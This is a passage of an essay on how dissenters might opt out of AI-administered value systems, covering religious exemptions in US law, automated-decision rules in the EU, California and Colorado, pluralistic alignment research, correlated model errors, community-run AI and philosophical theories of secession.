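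The latest case concerned five storybooks with gay and transgender characters, which the schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, used with children in kindergarten through fifth grade. The schools first let parents take their children out of those lessons, but in March 2023 they said they would stop doing so because the number of requests was disrupting classes. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the parents would probably win, and that until the case ended the schools must tell them before using the books and excuse their children. It held that the lessons, like high school for the Amish, posed "a very real threat of undermining" the parents' religious teaching. It therefore required the schools to show a compelling reason for refusing exemptions, even if their policy was neutral toward religion.

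The schools couldn't show that exemptions were too much trouble, partly because they already made so many other exceptions. They excused children from sex education, avoided holding tests on dozens of religious and cultural days, and taught separate lessons to many pupils who were still learning English. It would be even harder to argue that exemptions are too much trouble for an AI system that tailors its service to each user.

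The majority also rejected the argument that unhappy parents could use private schools, many of which cost $10,000 a year or more. By this reasoning, a person doesn't lose her claim to an exemption just because she is free to leave.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that hearing about an idea in class doesn't stop anyone from practicing a religion. Teachers weren't allowed to ask pupils to change their views, and parents could still object through the school district's appeals process. She thought the majority's test had no clear limit. This would be a serious problem for an AI tutor, since almost anything it tells a child about history or biology might undermine some parent's teaching.

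Uddin (2025), in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, reads the ruling more narrowly, as a decision about how to live in a pluralist society and not as permission to remove gay and transgender people from the curriculum. The majority said that excusing some children gives their parents no control over what the others learn. In practice it might give them some, because a school that can't cope with the absences may drop the books for everyone.

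### A test in four steps

The three cases don't add up to one legal rule, and *Smith* rejects case-by-case weighing for most neutral laws. But they suggest four questions that the designers of a collective value system could ask about a request for an exemption:

1. **Is the objection sincere?** The judge asks whether the person really holds the belief, and not whether the belief is true. Nobody seriously doubted the Amish, who had lived by theirs for almost three centuries.
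2. **How large is the burden?** Having to do something one believes is wrong is usually worse than having to hear about it. The justices in *Mahmoud* disagreed mainly over how much hearing about it can matter.
3. **Does the exemption harm anyone else?** Amish teenagers on a farm didn't endanger the public. The Maryland schools feared that children with gay parents would feel stigmatized when classmates walked out, but the majority wasn't persuaded.
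4. **Can the person do something else instead?** The Amish taught their children a trade. Many countries have let pacifists work in hospitals instead of joining the army. A substitute keeps an exemption from becoming a privilege and puts off people who only want to avoid a chore.

Suppose a hospital has too few intensive-care beds, and its AI system gives them to the patients who would gain the most years of life. A religious community objects that every life is equally precious, however long it is likely to last, and asks for an exemption.

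The members seem sincere. They already draw lots for scarce places in their own clinic, and the young ones support the request even though the AI's ranking favors them. The burden is large for a member who needs a bed, because the hospital may let her die for a reason she believes is wicked. It is much smaller for a healthy member who only knows that the hospital ranks other people this way. So the members have a good case for changing how the hospital treats them, but not for changing the rule for everyone.

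Harm to others is the main difficulty. If the hospital ignored members' ages, an 80-year-old member could take a bed from a 30-year-old outsider. A substitute can prevent this. If ten members need beds and the AI's ranking would have admitted six of them, the hospital could set aside six beds for the community and let all ten draw lots. Each member would then have a 60% chance of getting a bed, and outsiders would get as many beds as before.

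This arrangement also makes sincerity less important to outsiders. Suppose an 80-year-old who would have had a 10% chance under the ranking pretends to convert. The community's expected number of beds rises from 6 to 6.1, but eleven people now share them, so each has a chance of about 55%. The newcomer gains a lot, but at the expense of the other members. A young member who would have had a 95% chance under the ranking now gives up about 40 percentage points by staying, which is good evidence that she is sincere.

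The strictest members may refuse this arrangement because the AI's ranking still determines how many beds they get. The hospital will also save fewer years of life among members, which is easier to accept for adults who chose the arrangement than for their children.

### When the judge can read people well

Courts and draft boards can't see into people's minds, so they look at outward signs, such as church membership or years of practice. This favors members of old, organized religions over someone who worked out her objections alone. An AI system that had talked with her for years might recognize her conviction even if she had never joined a group to express it. It could also answer Barry's question about helmets by excusing every rider whose objection is strong enough, whether or not he wears a turban. And governments would no longer need to make substitute duties unpleasant to deter cheats.

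Even a good judge makes mistakes, though, and most of them may hurt honest people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for an exemption, 900 of them sincerely, and the system judges each applicant correctly 95% of the time. It turns away 45 sincere people and lets through 5 cheats. The 45 need a way to appeal, and for that they need reasons they can dispute. If the system turned an applicant away because she worked on a Saturday in March, she can explain why she did, but she can't do much about a sincerity score of 30%.

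Sincerity is also a matter of degree. Many believers have doubts, and some keep practicing in the hope that belief will follow. A human judge rarely finds this out. An AI system that did might refuse exemptions to people whose faith is ordinary, or treat a belief as already gone because it predicts the belief will fade within a few years. The system would also be judging objections to its own rules, which is a good reason to have someone else decide.

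An applicant might also object to the AI knowing so much about her. To be excused from its monitoring, she would first have to let it examine her more closely than it examines anyone else. The hospital's lottery avoids this problem because it works without anyone finding out what the members really believe.

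## Individual opt-outs in today's law and AI products

Someone who asks for an exemption on grounds of conscience usually has to explain her beliefs. Laws on automated decisions give people rights they can use without giving a reason, but these rights mostly protect them from having a machine decide their case, not from the values applied in the decision. Suppose a rental company's software rejects applicants who change jobs often. An applicant might object that no person looked at her case, or she might object to the policy itself. If she appeals and a manager applies the same policy by hand, her first objection has been met, but she is still rejected under the policy.

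### Three laws on automated decisions

The European Union restricts automated decisions through Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. Rules in California and Colorado take effect on 1 January 2027. Older accounts of Colorado's law often describe a 2024 act that never took effect. In May 2026, the state replaced that act with a narrower one, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The table draws on that statute for Colorado, Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) for Europe, and Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) for California.

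| | GDPR Article 22 | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies and public bodies that handle personal data | Businesses with about $28 million in revenue, data on 100,000 consumers or households, or most of their income from selling data | Anyone doing business in the state, including nonprofits |
| What triggers the right | A decision with legal or similarly serious effects, made solely by automated means | A decision on finance, housing, education, work or health care, made without real human involvement | A refusal or much worse terms in those areas, insurance or public services, if software materially influenced the decision |
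| What the person gets | A ban on such decisions, or human review where an exception allows them | An opt-out or a human appeal, whichever the business prefers | Human review afterwards, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Main exceptions | Contracts, explicit consent, decisions that a law authorizes | Some admission, hiring, work-assignment and pay decisions | Most health-care providers, insurers under separate state rules, fraud checks |

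Data protection authorities say European companies can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying an employee to approve every score. Human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". The EU's highest court went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it relies on it heavily.

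The exceptions to Article 22 are wide, though. A company can rely on a contract or on the person's consent, but she can still explain her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The law can also authorize automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and this exception is most useful to governments, which pass the laws and are the hardest organizations for a dissenter to leave.

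Uber's fine of 825 million euros shows what Article 22 protects. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that 171 French drivers complained that Uber's software had shut them out. The Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 the software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without adequate human review. The authority also objected to the lack of explanations. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber might have satisfied the authority by having a manager study each file before applying the same ratings policy, but that would not have helped a driver who thinks customers' ratings shouldn't decide who works.

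Even this protection is shrinking in some places. Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 and now permits most automated decisions with significant effects, subject to safeguards. In the EU, authorities have read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone complains, but the European Commission has tried to change that reading. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states have agreed their position on a wider package of GDPR changes and will now negotiate with the European Parliament.

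California's rules come closest to a real opt-out. A business has to warn people before it uses the software and explain what will happen if they refuse it. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* points out that the business can't demand extra identifying data from someone who opts out. But a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision, so the tenant would have to face the software first even if she objected.

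Colorado's act covers more decisions but gives people a weaker right. It applies even if a manager makes the final decision, as long as the software's score was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. But the tenant can't refuse the software in advance. She can only ask for a human reviewer after the company turns her down. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the software and must not defer to it. She can correct a wrong date in her employment record, but the act gives her no right to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". If the company ignores her, she can't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. A challenge by the AI company xAI might also delay the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

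The Colorado act also leaves out many of the ways an AI's values reach people, including search, product recommendations, content moderation and the personalization of lessons. It excludes chatbots that give information or advice, provided nobody markets them for important decisions and their terms forbid that use. The act therefore doesn't help a parent who dislikes what an AI tutor teaches. A patient whom a hospital's AI ranks too low for an intensive-care bed wouldn't get a right to human review either, because most hospitals owe patients only a general notice that they use such technology.

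Human review could seem pointless once machines make fewer mistakes than people. Min argues in *The ADM moment* that this weakens the case for laws that require human oversight to catch errors, but not for the rights in privacy law, which rest on self-determination. On this view, the tenant may want a person to decide her case even if the person is more likely to get it wrong. This is a good defense of the right to avoid a machine, and it would also support a right to avoid the machine's values, but none of these three laws grants that second right.

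### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2023), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, propose a stronger protection than an appeal. A rule that software has learned from data will be wrong about some people, through no fault of theirs. Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker shouldn't presume that the rule suits a particular person, even if it is highly accurate on average. Before applying the rule, the decision-maker should take reasonable care to rule out that the person is an exception.

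Suppose the rental company's rule is wrong about 500 of 10,000 applicants, an error rate of 5%. The applicants include 200 farm workers who change jobs with every harvest but always pay their rent. The rule is wrong about 80 of them, an error rate of 40% that the overall figure doesn't show. Cen and Raghavan would have the company consider how far the rule takes account of an applicant's circumstances, how uncertain its prediction about her is, and how much a mistake would harm her. A landlord who might leave a family homeless needs to take far more care than a streaming service, which does little harm by recommending the wrong film.

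The proposal moves the burden from the tenant, who may not know why the software rejected her, to the company. But it protects only people whom the rule misjudges by its own standard. A tenant who is likely to miss payments and believes housing shouldn't depend on income isn't an exception in this sense. The company could study her case carefully, predict her payments correctly and still turn her away.

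### Choosing an assistant's values

People have more choice over the AI they use themselves, though they can change its manner much more than its values. Anthropic's constitution lets users ask Claude to use crude language, give blunt feedback, or stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal troubles, provided nothing suggests they are in danger. Under the constitution, these requests are context that changes the best answer, while the underlying norms stay the same. OpenAI's Model Spec lets users override many defaults within limits set by OpenAI and developers.

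A *steerable* model would go further. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) uses the term for a model that can faithfully adopt a chosen outlook, so that a Catholic and a secular humanist could each get moral advice in their own tradition. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain why people might need this. Like Neuman, they worry that training produces a consensus that nobody holds, and they cite research in which ChatGPT's cultural profile matched no real population. They also gave four models 91 invented requests that involved conflicting aims, reasonable disagreement or missing information. Only 13.7% of the answers handled the difficulty properly. The test was small and isn't presented as a ranking of models, but it suggests that models often miss disagreements they would have to detect before anyone could steer them through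 those disagreements.

A model asked to adopt an outlook may not do so. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) told models to answer opinion polls as members of particular American groups would, and the answers still differed substantially from those of the real groups. Today's models are far better at following instructions, but they may still imitate a group's best-known opinions and miss the members who disagree. That would poorly serve someone who disagrees with their own dissenting group.

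She can get more control from an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained system so that anyone can run and retrain it. Running one no longer requires a data center. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, the political scientist Allison Stanger (2026) describes a chip that NVIDIA and Microsoft announced in May for ordinary laptops, which can run a model with 120 billion of these numbers. Nobody can change a downloaded model without its owner's knowledge. Stanger warns, however, that the maker of an AI agent still controls it on a home computer if the agent runs under permissions that the maker wrote and can change.

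An open-weight model also comes with its developer's values, and removing them takes work. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Outsiders can therefore change a model's values after its release, but most people don't have Perplexity's engineers and would have to choose among versions that somebody else had retrained.

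National models let countries opt out in a similar way. Swiss universities released Apertus, an open-weight model, in 2025 and used Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus to guide its answers to controversial questions. Since 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A national model frees a government from a foreign company's values, but it may leave domestic dissenters worse off if the government then discourages alternatives. Apertus is some help to individuals because anyone can download it, including people outside Switzerland who prefer its values to their own country's.

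### When every system gives the same answer

Switching systems is useful only if the next one differs from the last. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an employer who rejects somebody for an arbitrary reason doesn't usually wrong her, since another employer will have different quirks. But if all employers use the same software, or different software built from the same data, one quirk can shut her out of a whole profession, and this repeated rejection does wrong her. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to the decisions so that the same people don't lose every time.

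Suppose each system wrongly rejects 30% of suitable applicants, and the labor market relies on *k* systems whose mistakes are unrelated. The share of suitable applicants whom every employer rejects is

0.3ᵏ

With one system, every employer rejects the same 30% of suitable applicants. A second system reduces the share rejected everywhere to 9%, and a third to 2.7%. Each employer still turns away 30% of suitable applicants, so none would notice a difference. The benefit depends on the systems' mistakes being unrelated, and researchers have tested whether they are.

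Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test results and a résumé-screening task. On one set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made especially similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes when they came from different companies. Better models harm fewer people because they make fewer mistakes, but a person who is harmed may find that every other good model makes the same mistake.

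Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and studied more than 70 models. When 25 of the models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers fell into two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of a set of answers. Scoring models, which developers use to rate other models' answers, matched the human ratings less well where people's tastes differed. This could help explain why the answers are so similar, because a scoring model that doesn't account for unusual tastes can't reward answers that satisfy them.

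The evidence about models' values is more mixed than the evidence about their metaphors and test errors. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that more capable models had more similar preferences. But Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, and the models differed significantly on over 70,000 of them. For example, Claude models leaned toward ethical responsibility and Google's Gemini models toward emotional depth.

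Switching therefore changes some of the values a user gets, mainly where two widely shared values conflict. The differences fall within a fairly narrow range, since all four companies train assistants for a mass market on much the same human writing. A user who finds one assistant too cautious can probably find a bolder one, but someone whose values lie outside that range, such as a member of a strict religious order, may find that none of the four assistants shares them. All these studies used models well behind today's best, but if the link between ability and similarity holds, more capable models will not solve this problem.

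### Letting many communities set the norms

Changing this would mean drawing AI's norms from more sources. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that people's disagreements are misunderstandings that enough thought would clear up, which they associate with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In their view, societies hold together because they have ways to settle conflicts, even though their members want different things. Trying to align an AI with a whole society may therefore impose one group's values on the others.

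They suggest asking instead what is *appropriate* in a given setting. An assistant for writing fantasy games should be able to describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. Moderators of online forums already work this way, enforcing one set of rules among comedians and another on a technical help page. A later paper by Leibo and colleagues, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), proposes that communities customize AI systems for themselves and that many overlapping bodies share in governing them.

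On this account, an individual opt-out has limited effect. Leibo and colleagues observe that one person acting alone can't change what strangers consider appropriate, though a group acting together can. A lone user can give her assistant new instructions, but only a community can give it a tradition, with precedents, arguments and other people who will notice its mistakes. Even so, if a hundred communities customize the same underlying model, they would get different manners and rules but possibly the same blind spots that Kim and colleagues measured.

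### Portable histories and library-run AI

Stanger has a more detailed plan for making exit practical. People who have spent months correcting an assistant can't take that history to a rival, so they have to start over if they leave. Stanger wants *portability*, which would let people move their accumulated context between companies as they now move a phone number between carriers. She considers this the promise that turns good governance into rights, because someone who can't leave "is a subject" and not a citizen. Her plan would also require users to prove who and where they are to get the most dangerous capabilities, require operators to prove what software they run without reading what users do with it, and replace the single company in control with a *federation* of local bodies.

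The members of this federation would run small AI systems called Kami. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford developed the idea, and the name comes from Japanese spirits that each belong to one place. Stanger imagines a county historical society whose Kami draws on a century of deeds, newspapers and recorded memories. A resident who asks about her grandmother's farm gets an answer that cites the box and folder it came from. If she spots a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the county's archive. The Kami has limited computing power, and it shuts down after three years unless the society's board votes to renew it. This default expiry makes it much less likely to lock in anyone's values than a system that runs until somebody stops it.

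Stanger would start with 100 to 150 libraries, congregations, union branches and similar institutions, at a cost of $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. That is an average of about $10 million each, or $3.3 million a year. She estimates the full federation would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, and compares this with the roughly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies will spend on infrastructure this year. The federation's annual cost would be 1.4% to 2.1% of that. But if all of the roughly 9,000 public libraries in the United States joined and nobody else did, each would have only $1.1 million to $1.7 million a year, so the plan would need large savings from sharing models and equipment.

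One objection is that the United States shouldn't scatter its efforts while it competes with China. Stanger replies that China will always be better at centralizing, so a democracy should rely on the variety that an authoritarian state can't permit. This is reasonable as a point about political strengths, but it doesn't show that a federation could keep up with the leading companies technically. The federation wouldn't need to keep up if the companies kept building the most powerful models and libraries adapted them, but the libraries would then depend on the companies again.

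Others would prefer an industry body that tests models before release, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026. Stanger responds by citing Facebook's Oversight Board, which received more than $200 million to act as a kind of supreme court for content. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board. She argues that a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. Passing safety tests also would not ensure that a model's users had a way to leave.

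The weakest part of her case is the claim that such a system already works in Taiwan. Her main example is a 2024 consultation in which 447 citizens, chosen to represent the population, discussed fraudulent advertisements that used faked videos. After weighing the drawbacks, many dropped their support for forcing platforms to reveal their algorithms, and the government used the results in a new law. This is good evidence that ordinary people can deliberate about technology, but not that thousands of libraries can run AI systems or that people would move between them.

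A local board can outvote a dissenter just as a national one can, and American library boards already fight over which books to keep. Portability would let her take her history to another town's Kami without moving house. But she could choose only the AI that works for her, and a rental company would still use its own software to decide whether she gets an apartment.

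## Secession by dissenting groups

A community that wants the rental company to use different software has to control the law where the company does business. Secession would give it that control, because a group that secedes takes territory with it. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* quotes the American philosopher Allen Buchanan's definition of the right to secede, in which becoming independent "includes the taking of territory".

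Philosophers argue mostly about *unilateral* secession, in which a group leaves without the state's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* notes that they often don't say whether such a group has only a liberty to leave or also a claim against interference. A dissenting community needs the claim, because a liberty alone doesn't oblige others to let it leave.

In a hypothetical country of 40 million people, one AI system runs the schools, hospitals and courts. Two million of the country's people belong to a church, and they all live in a province of 2.5 million. The system lets terminally ill patients choose to die, and it teaches children to make up their own minds about religion. The church believes both are gravely wrong. Nobody mistreats its members. They vote, worship freely and get the same services as everyone else, and the system excuses them from anything they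 can't in conscience take part in. But they are only 5% of the population, so they expect to lose every national vote on the system's values, and they want a state of their own.

### Leaving as a remedy

Buchanan would say that they have no right to one. He treats secession like revolution, as a last resort against serious and lasting injustice. His theory comes down to three conditions:

- The state has violated basic human rights on a large scale, unjustly annexed the group's territory, or persistently broken an agreement that let the group govern itself.
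- Nothing short of leaving would put this right.
- Leaving wouldn't cause even worse harm, such as a major war.

The church fails the first condition. The burden of proof is on the church because, in Buchanan's view, a state earns its claim to territory by providing justice to the people who live there, and it keeps that claim until someone shows it has failed. This gives governments an incentive to be just, since a just state is safe from a unilateral breakup.

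The church could still negotiate its way out or ask for self-government inside the country. In *Secession as a remedial right* (2007), the philosopher Michel Seymour agrees that nations may leave unilaterally only to remedy a wrong, but argues that they have a general right to self-determination even if nobody has wronged them.

An agreement on self-government would also strengthen the church's position later. If the country let the church write the value specification for its own schools, and the AI system then kept overriding that specification, the church would have a grievance that Buchanan recognizes. This gives the country a reason never to sign such an agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan has more recently considered adding to his list of injustices a refusal even to negotiate over self-government with a group that has a reasonable claim to it.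 That addition would remove much of the advantage of never signing.

### Leaving by choice

Other philosophers think a group may secede even from a just state. In *A Theory of Secession* (2005), Wellman imagines a society where parents choose their children's spouses and the law allows divorce only for mistreatment. The children would not be free to choose whom to live with. Wellman thinks a right to secede only from an unjust state is inadequate for the same reason.

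He doesn't conclude that any individual may leave at any time. A state has to govern a connected territory to keep the peace, and it couldn't do so if each household decided whether to belong. He therefore allows secession on these conditions:

- A majority in the territory wants it.
- The new state can do what states must do, such as keeping order and protecting people's rights.
- The state left behind can still do so too.

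The church passes Wellman's test for secession. Its members are 80% of the province, which has more people than Slovenia, and the other 37.5 million people can manage without them. Anyone who wants to stop the church from seceding would have to show that one of the two resulting states would fail. Wellman defends the right to secede but says he is no fan of secession. He compares his position to supporting no-fault divorce while believing that too many couples separate.

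Two earlier defenders of choice add conditions that could apply here. Harry Beran (1984) would deny secession to a group that meant to oppress people inside its new borders, wouldn't let part of its own territory secede in turn, or took land essential to the old state. Daniel Philpott (1995) wanted the new state to be at least as liberal and democratic as the old one. The church might fail Philpott's condition if it planned to make its doctrine compulsory in every school.

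Wellman's test requires a seceding group to meet a minimum standard of governance, not to match the existing government. If a group had to govern itself as well as the AI system governs it now, a good enough system could prevent any group from ever seceding.

### Leaving as a people

Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, give the right to groups of a certain kind. Supporters of a football club can't have a state, however many of them want one. Margalit and Raz reserve the right for what they call an *encompassing group*, which has six features:

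- It has a common culture that covers many important parts of life.
- People who grow up in it absorb that culture.
- Members belong partly because other members recognize them.
- Membership is a large part of how people see themselves.
- People belong because of who they are and not because of anything they have achieved.
- It is too large for everybody to know everybody else.

An encompassing group may decide on independence if it also meets these conditions:

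- It is a substantial majority in the territory.
- An overwhelming majority of it wants independence, and the wish is a lasting one.
- Its aim is to protect its culture and self-respect, and not, for example, to keep a uranium mine for itself.
- The new state is likely to respect the basic rights of everyone who lives there.
- Somebody takes steps to prevent serious harm to other countries.

Margalit and Raz say that some religious groups qualify. The church probably does if its members have grown up for generations with their own schools, holidays and customs. It doesn't if they are recent converts who share little except dislike of the AI system. The group therefore has to show that it is the right kind of group and has the right kind of reason. Once it has, its decision is binding even if it is mistaken, because the right only determines who decides.

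The British philosopher David Miller is stricter. He discusses only nations, which he says have a "strong claim" to a state that other considerations can outweigh. For his argument to apply, the church would have to be a nation as well as a religion. One of his reasons is that well-off people share their wealth more willingly with fellow nationals. This reason is less persuasive if nationalism makes the rich generous only toward one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that privileged groups have often used nationalism to resist redistribution.

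So Buchanan would deny the church a right to secede, Wellman would grant it, Margalit and Raz probably would too, and Miller probably would not. The encyclopedia entry traces part of the disagreement to risk. Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905, and it would have been unreasonable to make the Norwegians prove that Sweden had oppressed them. Croatia's departure from Yugoslavia in the early 1990s set off a war that people who knew the region's history had reason to fear. Buchanan's conditions suit secessions that risk war, while Wellman's suit those likely to be peaceful. If an AI system could reliably keep the peace during a separation, more cases would resemble Norway's, and Buchanan would lose one of his best reasons for requiring that a group suffer an injustice before it may secede.

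### Governing with borrowed machines

AI could also make Wellman's conditions very easy to meet. Wellman and his co-author Andrew Altman expect that requiring a seceding group to have a working government would prevent a country from dissolving into tiny enclaves. Angell and Huseby (2023) argue in *Secession and Political Capacity* that it wouldn't, even without AI. They imagine Jeff Bezos turning an Amazon warehouse into a state with a hundred citizens. It has no schools or hospitals, but he can fly in tutors and fly patients out. Poorer communities could pool their services or buy them abroad, as nearly every country already does with medicines. Even a hermit could qualify, because she has already had her education and may refuse medical care.

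AI tutors, doctors and clerks would let many more groups do this. Suppose a state has fixed costs of *F* dollars a year, whatever its size, and each citizen can pay *t* dollars a year toward them. The smallest population that can afford a state is

*F* / *t*

If a state's fixed costs are $1 billion and each person can pay $2,000, the state needs 500,000 people. If AI reduces the fixed costs to $20 million, the state needs only 10,000. Angell and Huseby use Aran, a mountain community in Catalonia with its own language and about that many people, as a borderline case.

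A group that buys government services from outside can lose them if the supplier stops selling. Angell and Huseby reply that a state which blocks willing sellers is interfering unjustly, and that such interference doesn't count against a group's capacity. But their reply assumes that there is another willing seller. If the church can get AI only from the system it is leaving, it is independent only as long as that system keeps serving it. A model that the church runs on its own computers would be safer, though it would still have values that someone else trained into it.

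AI also makes it easier to meet the condition that the state left behind can still function. A country that relies on a province's doctors and engineers may be unable to function without them, but a country whose machines do that work can let the province go. In the game between the nurse and the city council, the same change took away all the nurse's influence. AI can therefore strengthen a group's moral right to leave while weakening its power to enforce that right.

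### When the accused holds the evidence

Buchanan's theory requires someone to decide whether an injustice has occurred. Suppose church members start getting worse places on the housing waiting list. The AI system holds the records, and the country normally uses it to investigate complaints. It reports that the difference comes from family size and work history, and that religion played no part.

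The system's report clearing itself is weak evidence even if the system never invents anything. Suppose it has wronged the group in 50 of 100 disputes like this one. If its own inquiry detects only 20% of real wrongs, it finds 10 and clears itself in the other 90 cases, wrongly in 40 of them (44%). An independent inquiry that detects 90% of real wrongs would clear the system in 55 cases, wrongly in only 5 of them (9%).

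Margalit and Raz faced a similar problem. They admit that their theory makes groups judges in their own cause, and say that an impartial tribunal would be far better. They settled for self-judgment because no international tribunal could enforce its decisions, and they saw no prospect of one that could. An AI system that governs many communities might be able to enforce its decisions, but it can't be impartial about itself.

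One remedy is to give outside investigators full access to the AI system's records, and to presume that the dissenting group is right if the system withholds them. The presumption moves the burden of proof to the side that has the evidence. Using a different AI as the investigator would help less if the two AIs make similar mistakes, as leading models often do.

Better evidence won't settle a dispute over what counts as an injustice, however. Suppose the system closes a church school on the grounds that its teaching harms children. Both sides agree on what happened, but the church calls it persecution. An investigator who shares the system's values will probably clear the system. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing on a list of violations before either knows which side the list will favor.

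### Threats, splinters and people left behind

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that secession is sometimes justified but opposes including a right to secede in constitutions. He argues that if a province can leave whenever it loses a vote, it can threaten to leave before every vote, which gives it something close to a veto. Its politicians will also put less effort into persuading others.

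Buchanan replies that a constitution can make leaving slow and difficult without forbidding it. Ethiopia's constitution requires a two-thirds vote in the group's legislative council and then a majority in a referendum, which the federal government has up to three years to hold. These hurdles should discourage bluffers more than sincere dissenters, since the church's members will still object to the system's values after three years, while a province that only wants a tax cut may have lost interest. Wellman welcomes the extra leverage because he thinks it would make corrupt democracies behave better. A right to leave can also encourage groups to join, since a wary community might agree to try a shared AI system if it knew it could leave.

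Critics also worry that secession would never stop. If the province may leave the country, a city may leave the province, and a neighborhood may leave the city. Wellman answered that small groups can't run states, but AI makes that doubtful. Angell and Huseby accept the result. They think it is good, other things being equal, for people to govern themselves in groups of whatever size they like, provided they leave the others an equal share of resources per person.

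I think the strongest objection concerns the half million people in the province who don't belong to the church.

If 20% of the people in a seceding territory reject the dissenting group's values, they would become a minority in a state founded on those values. Lister, a legal philosopher, warns that some leading theories of secession would make forced population transfers almost inevitable in practice, although no major theorist supports such transfers.

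Further secession can reduce this problem. Suppose 300,000 of the half million live in one city and vote to stay with the old country. The new state then has 2.2 million people, of whom 200,000, or 9%, are outsiders. Beran's rule that seceders must let others secede in turn would allow the city to do this, so anyone worried about trapped minorities has a reason to accept some further secession. But the remaining 200,000 are scattered, so no border can separate them from their neighbors. They would need protection inside the new state, and perhaps dual citizenship or compensation.

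### A vote that starts a negotiation

Canada has a procedure that avoids choosing between these theories. In 1995, voters in Quebec rejected independence by only 50.6% to 49.4%, and the federal government then asked the country's highest court whether the province could leave unilaterally. The judges said no in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), but they also said that the rest of Canada couldn't ignore a vote to leave. They described a process with four steps:

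1. The province holds a referendum, and a clear majority votes to leave in answer to a clear question.
2. The federal government and the other provinces must then negotiate in good faith.
3. The negotiators have to reconcile two legitimate majorities, Quebec's and Canada's, and neither overrides the other. They must also respect federalism, democracy, the rule of law and the rights of minorities.
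4. If they agree, they amend the constitution and the province leaves. If they don't, the vote has no legal effect on its own.

In its ruling on Quebec's secession, Canada's Supreme Court accepted that even honest negotiations might fail, and declined to say what would happen then. It also left politicians to decide what counts as a clear majority. The federal government's draft law, in a version annotated by the Privy Council Office, repeats the court's view that a clear majority requires a "qualitative evaluation" and more than simple majority rule. Quebec responded with its own law, which makes 50% plus one vote enough. An AI-run country could avoid that dispute by fixing the threshold before any group asks to leave.

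Under this procedure, the church's 80% vote would oblige the country to negotiate, even though nobody has wronged the church's members. The country could insist on protection for the half million outsiders, and the church could insist on a serious answer. If the country refused to talk at all, the church might then have the grievance that Buchanan has considered adding to his list.

But the duty to negotiate depends heavily on outside pressure. The Supreme Court of Canada expected a side that behaved badly to lose legitimacy, which could affect whether other countries recognized Quebec. A worldwide AI system would have no outside countries to pressure it, so its value specification would have to include the duty to negotiate from the start. The system also shouldn't advise both sides, since it would know the church's lowest acceptable offer while bargaining for the country.

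### Leaving without land

If the two million church members were scattered across the country, they would have no territory to take. Margalit and Raz say that a group with no majority anywhere has no right to self-determination. Two Austrian socialists, Karl Renner and Otto Bauer, worked on this problem around 1900, when Germans, Czechs and other peoples of the Habsburg empire lived in the same towns.

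Karl Renner and Otto Bauer proposed that nations should be associations of people, like churches, rather than owners of land. Each adult would declare a nationality and join that nation's association, wherever they lived. The association would tax its members and run their schools and cultural institutions, while the state handled common matters such as defense. Estonia tried a version of this with a 1925 law that let minorities of at least 3,000 people govern their own schools and culture. Its Germans and Jews both did so.

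A church could run schools and hospitals for its members in every town, using AI that follows the church's own value specification, while their neighbors kept the general one. Nobody would have to move, and no border would put people under a specification they reject.
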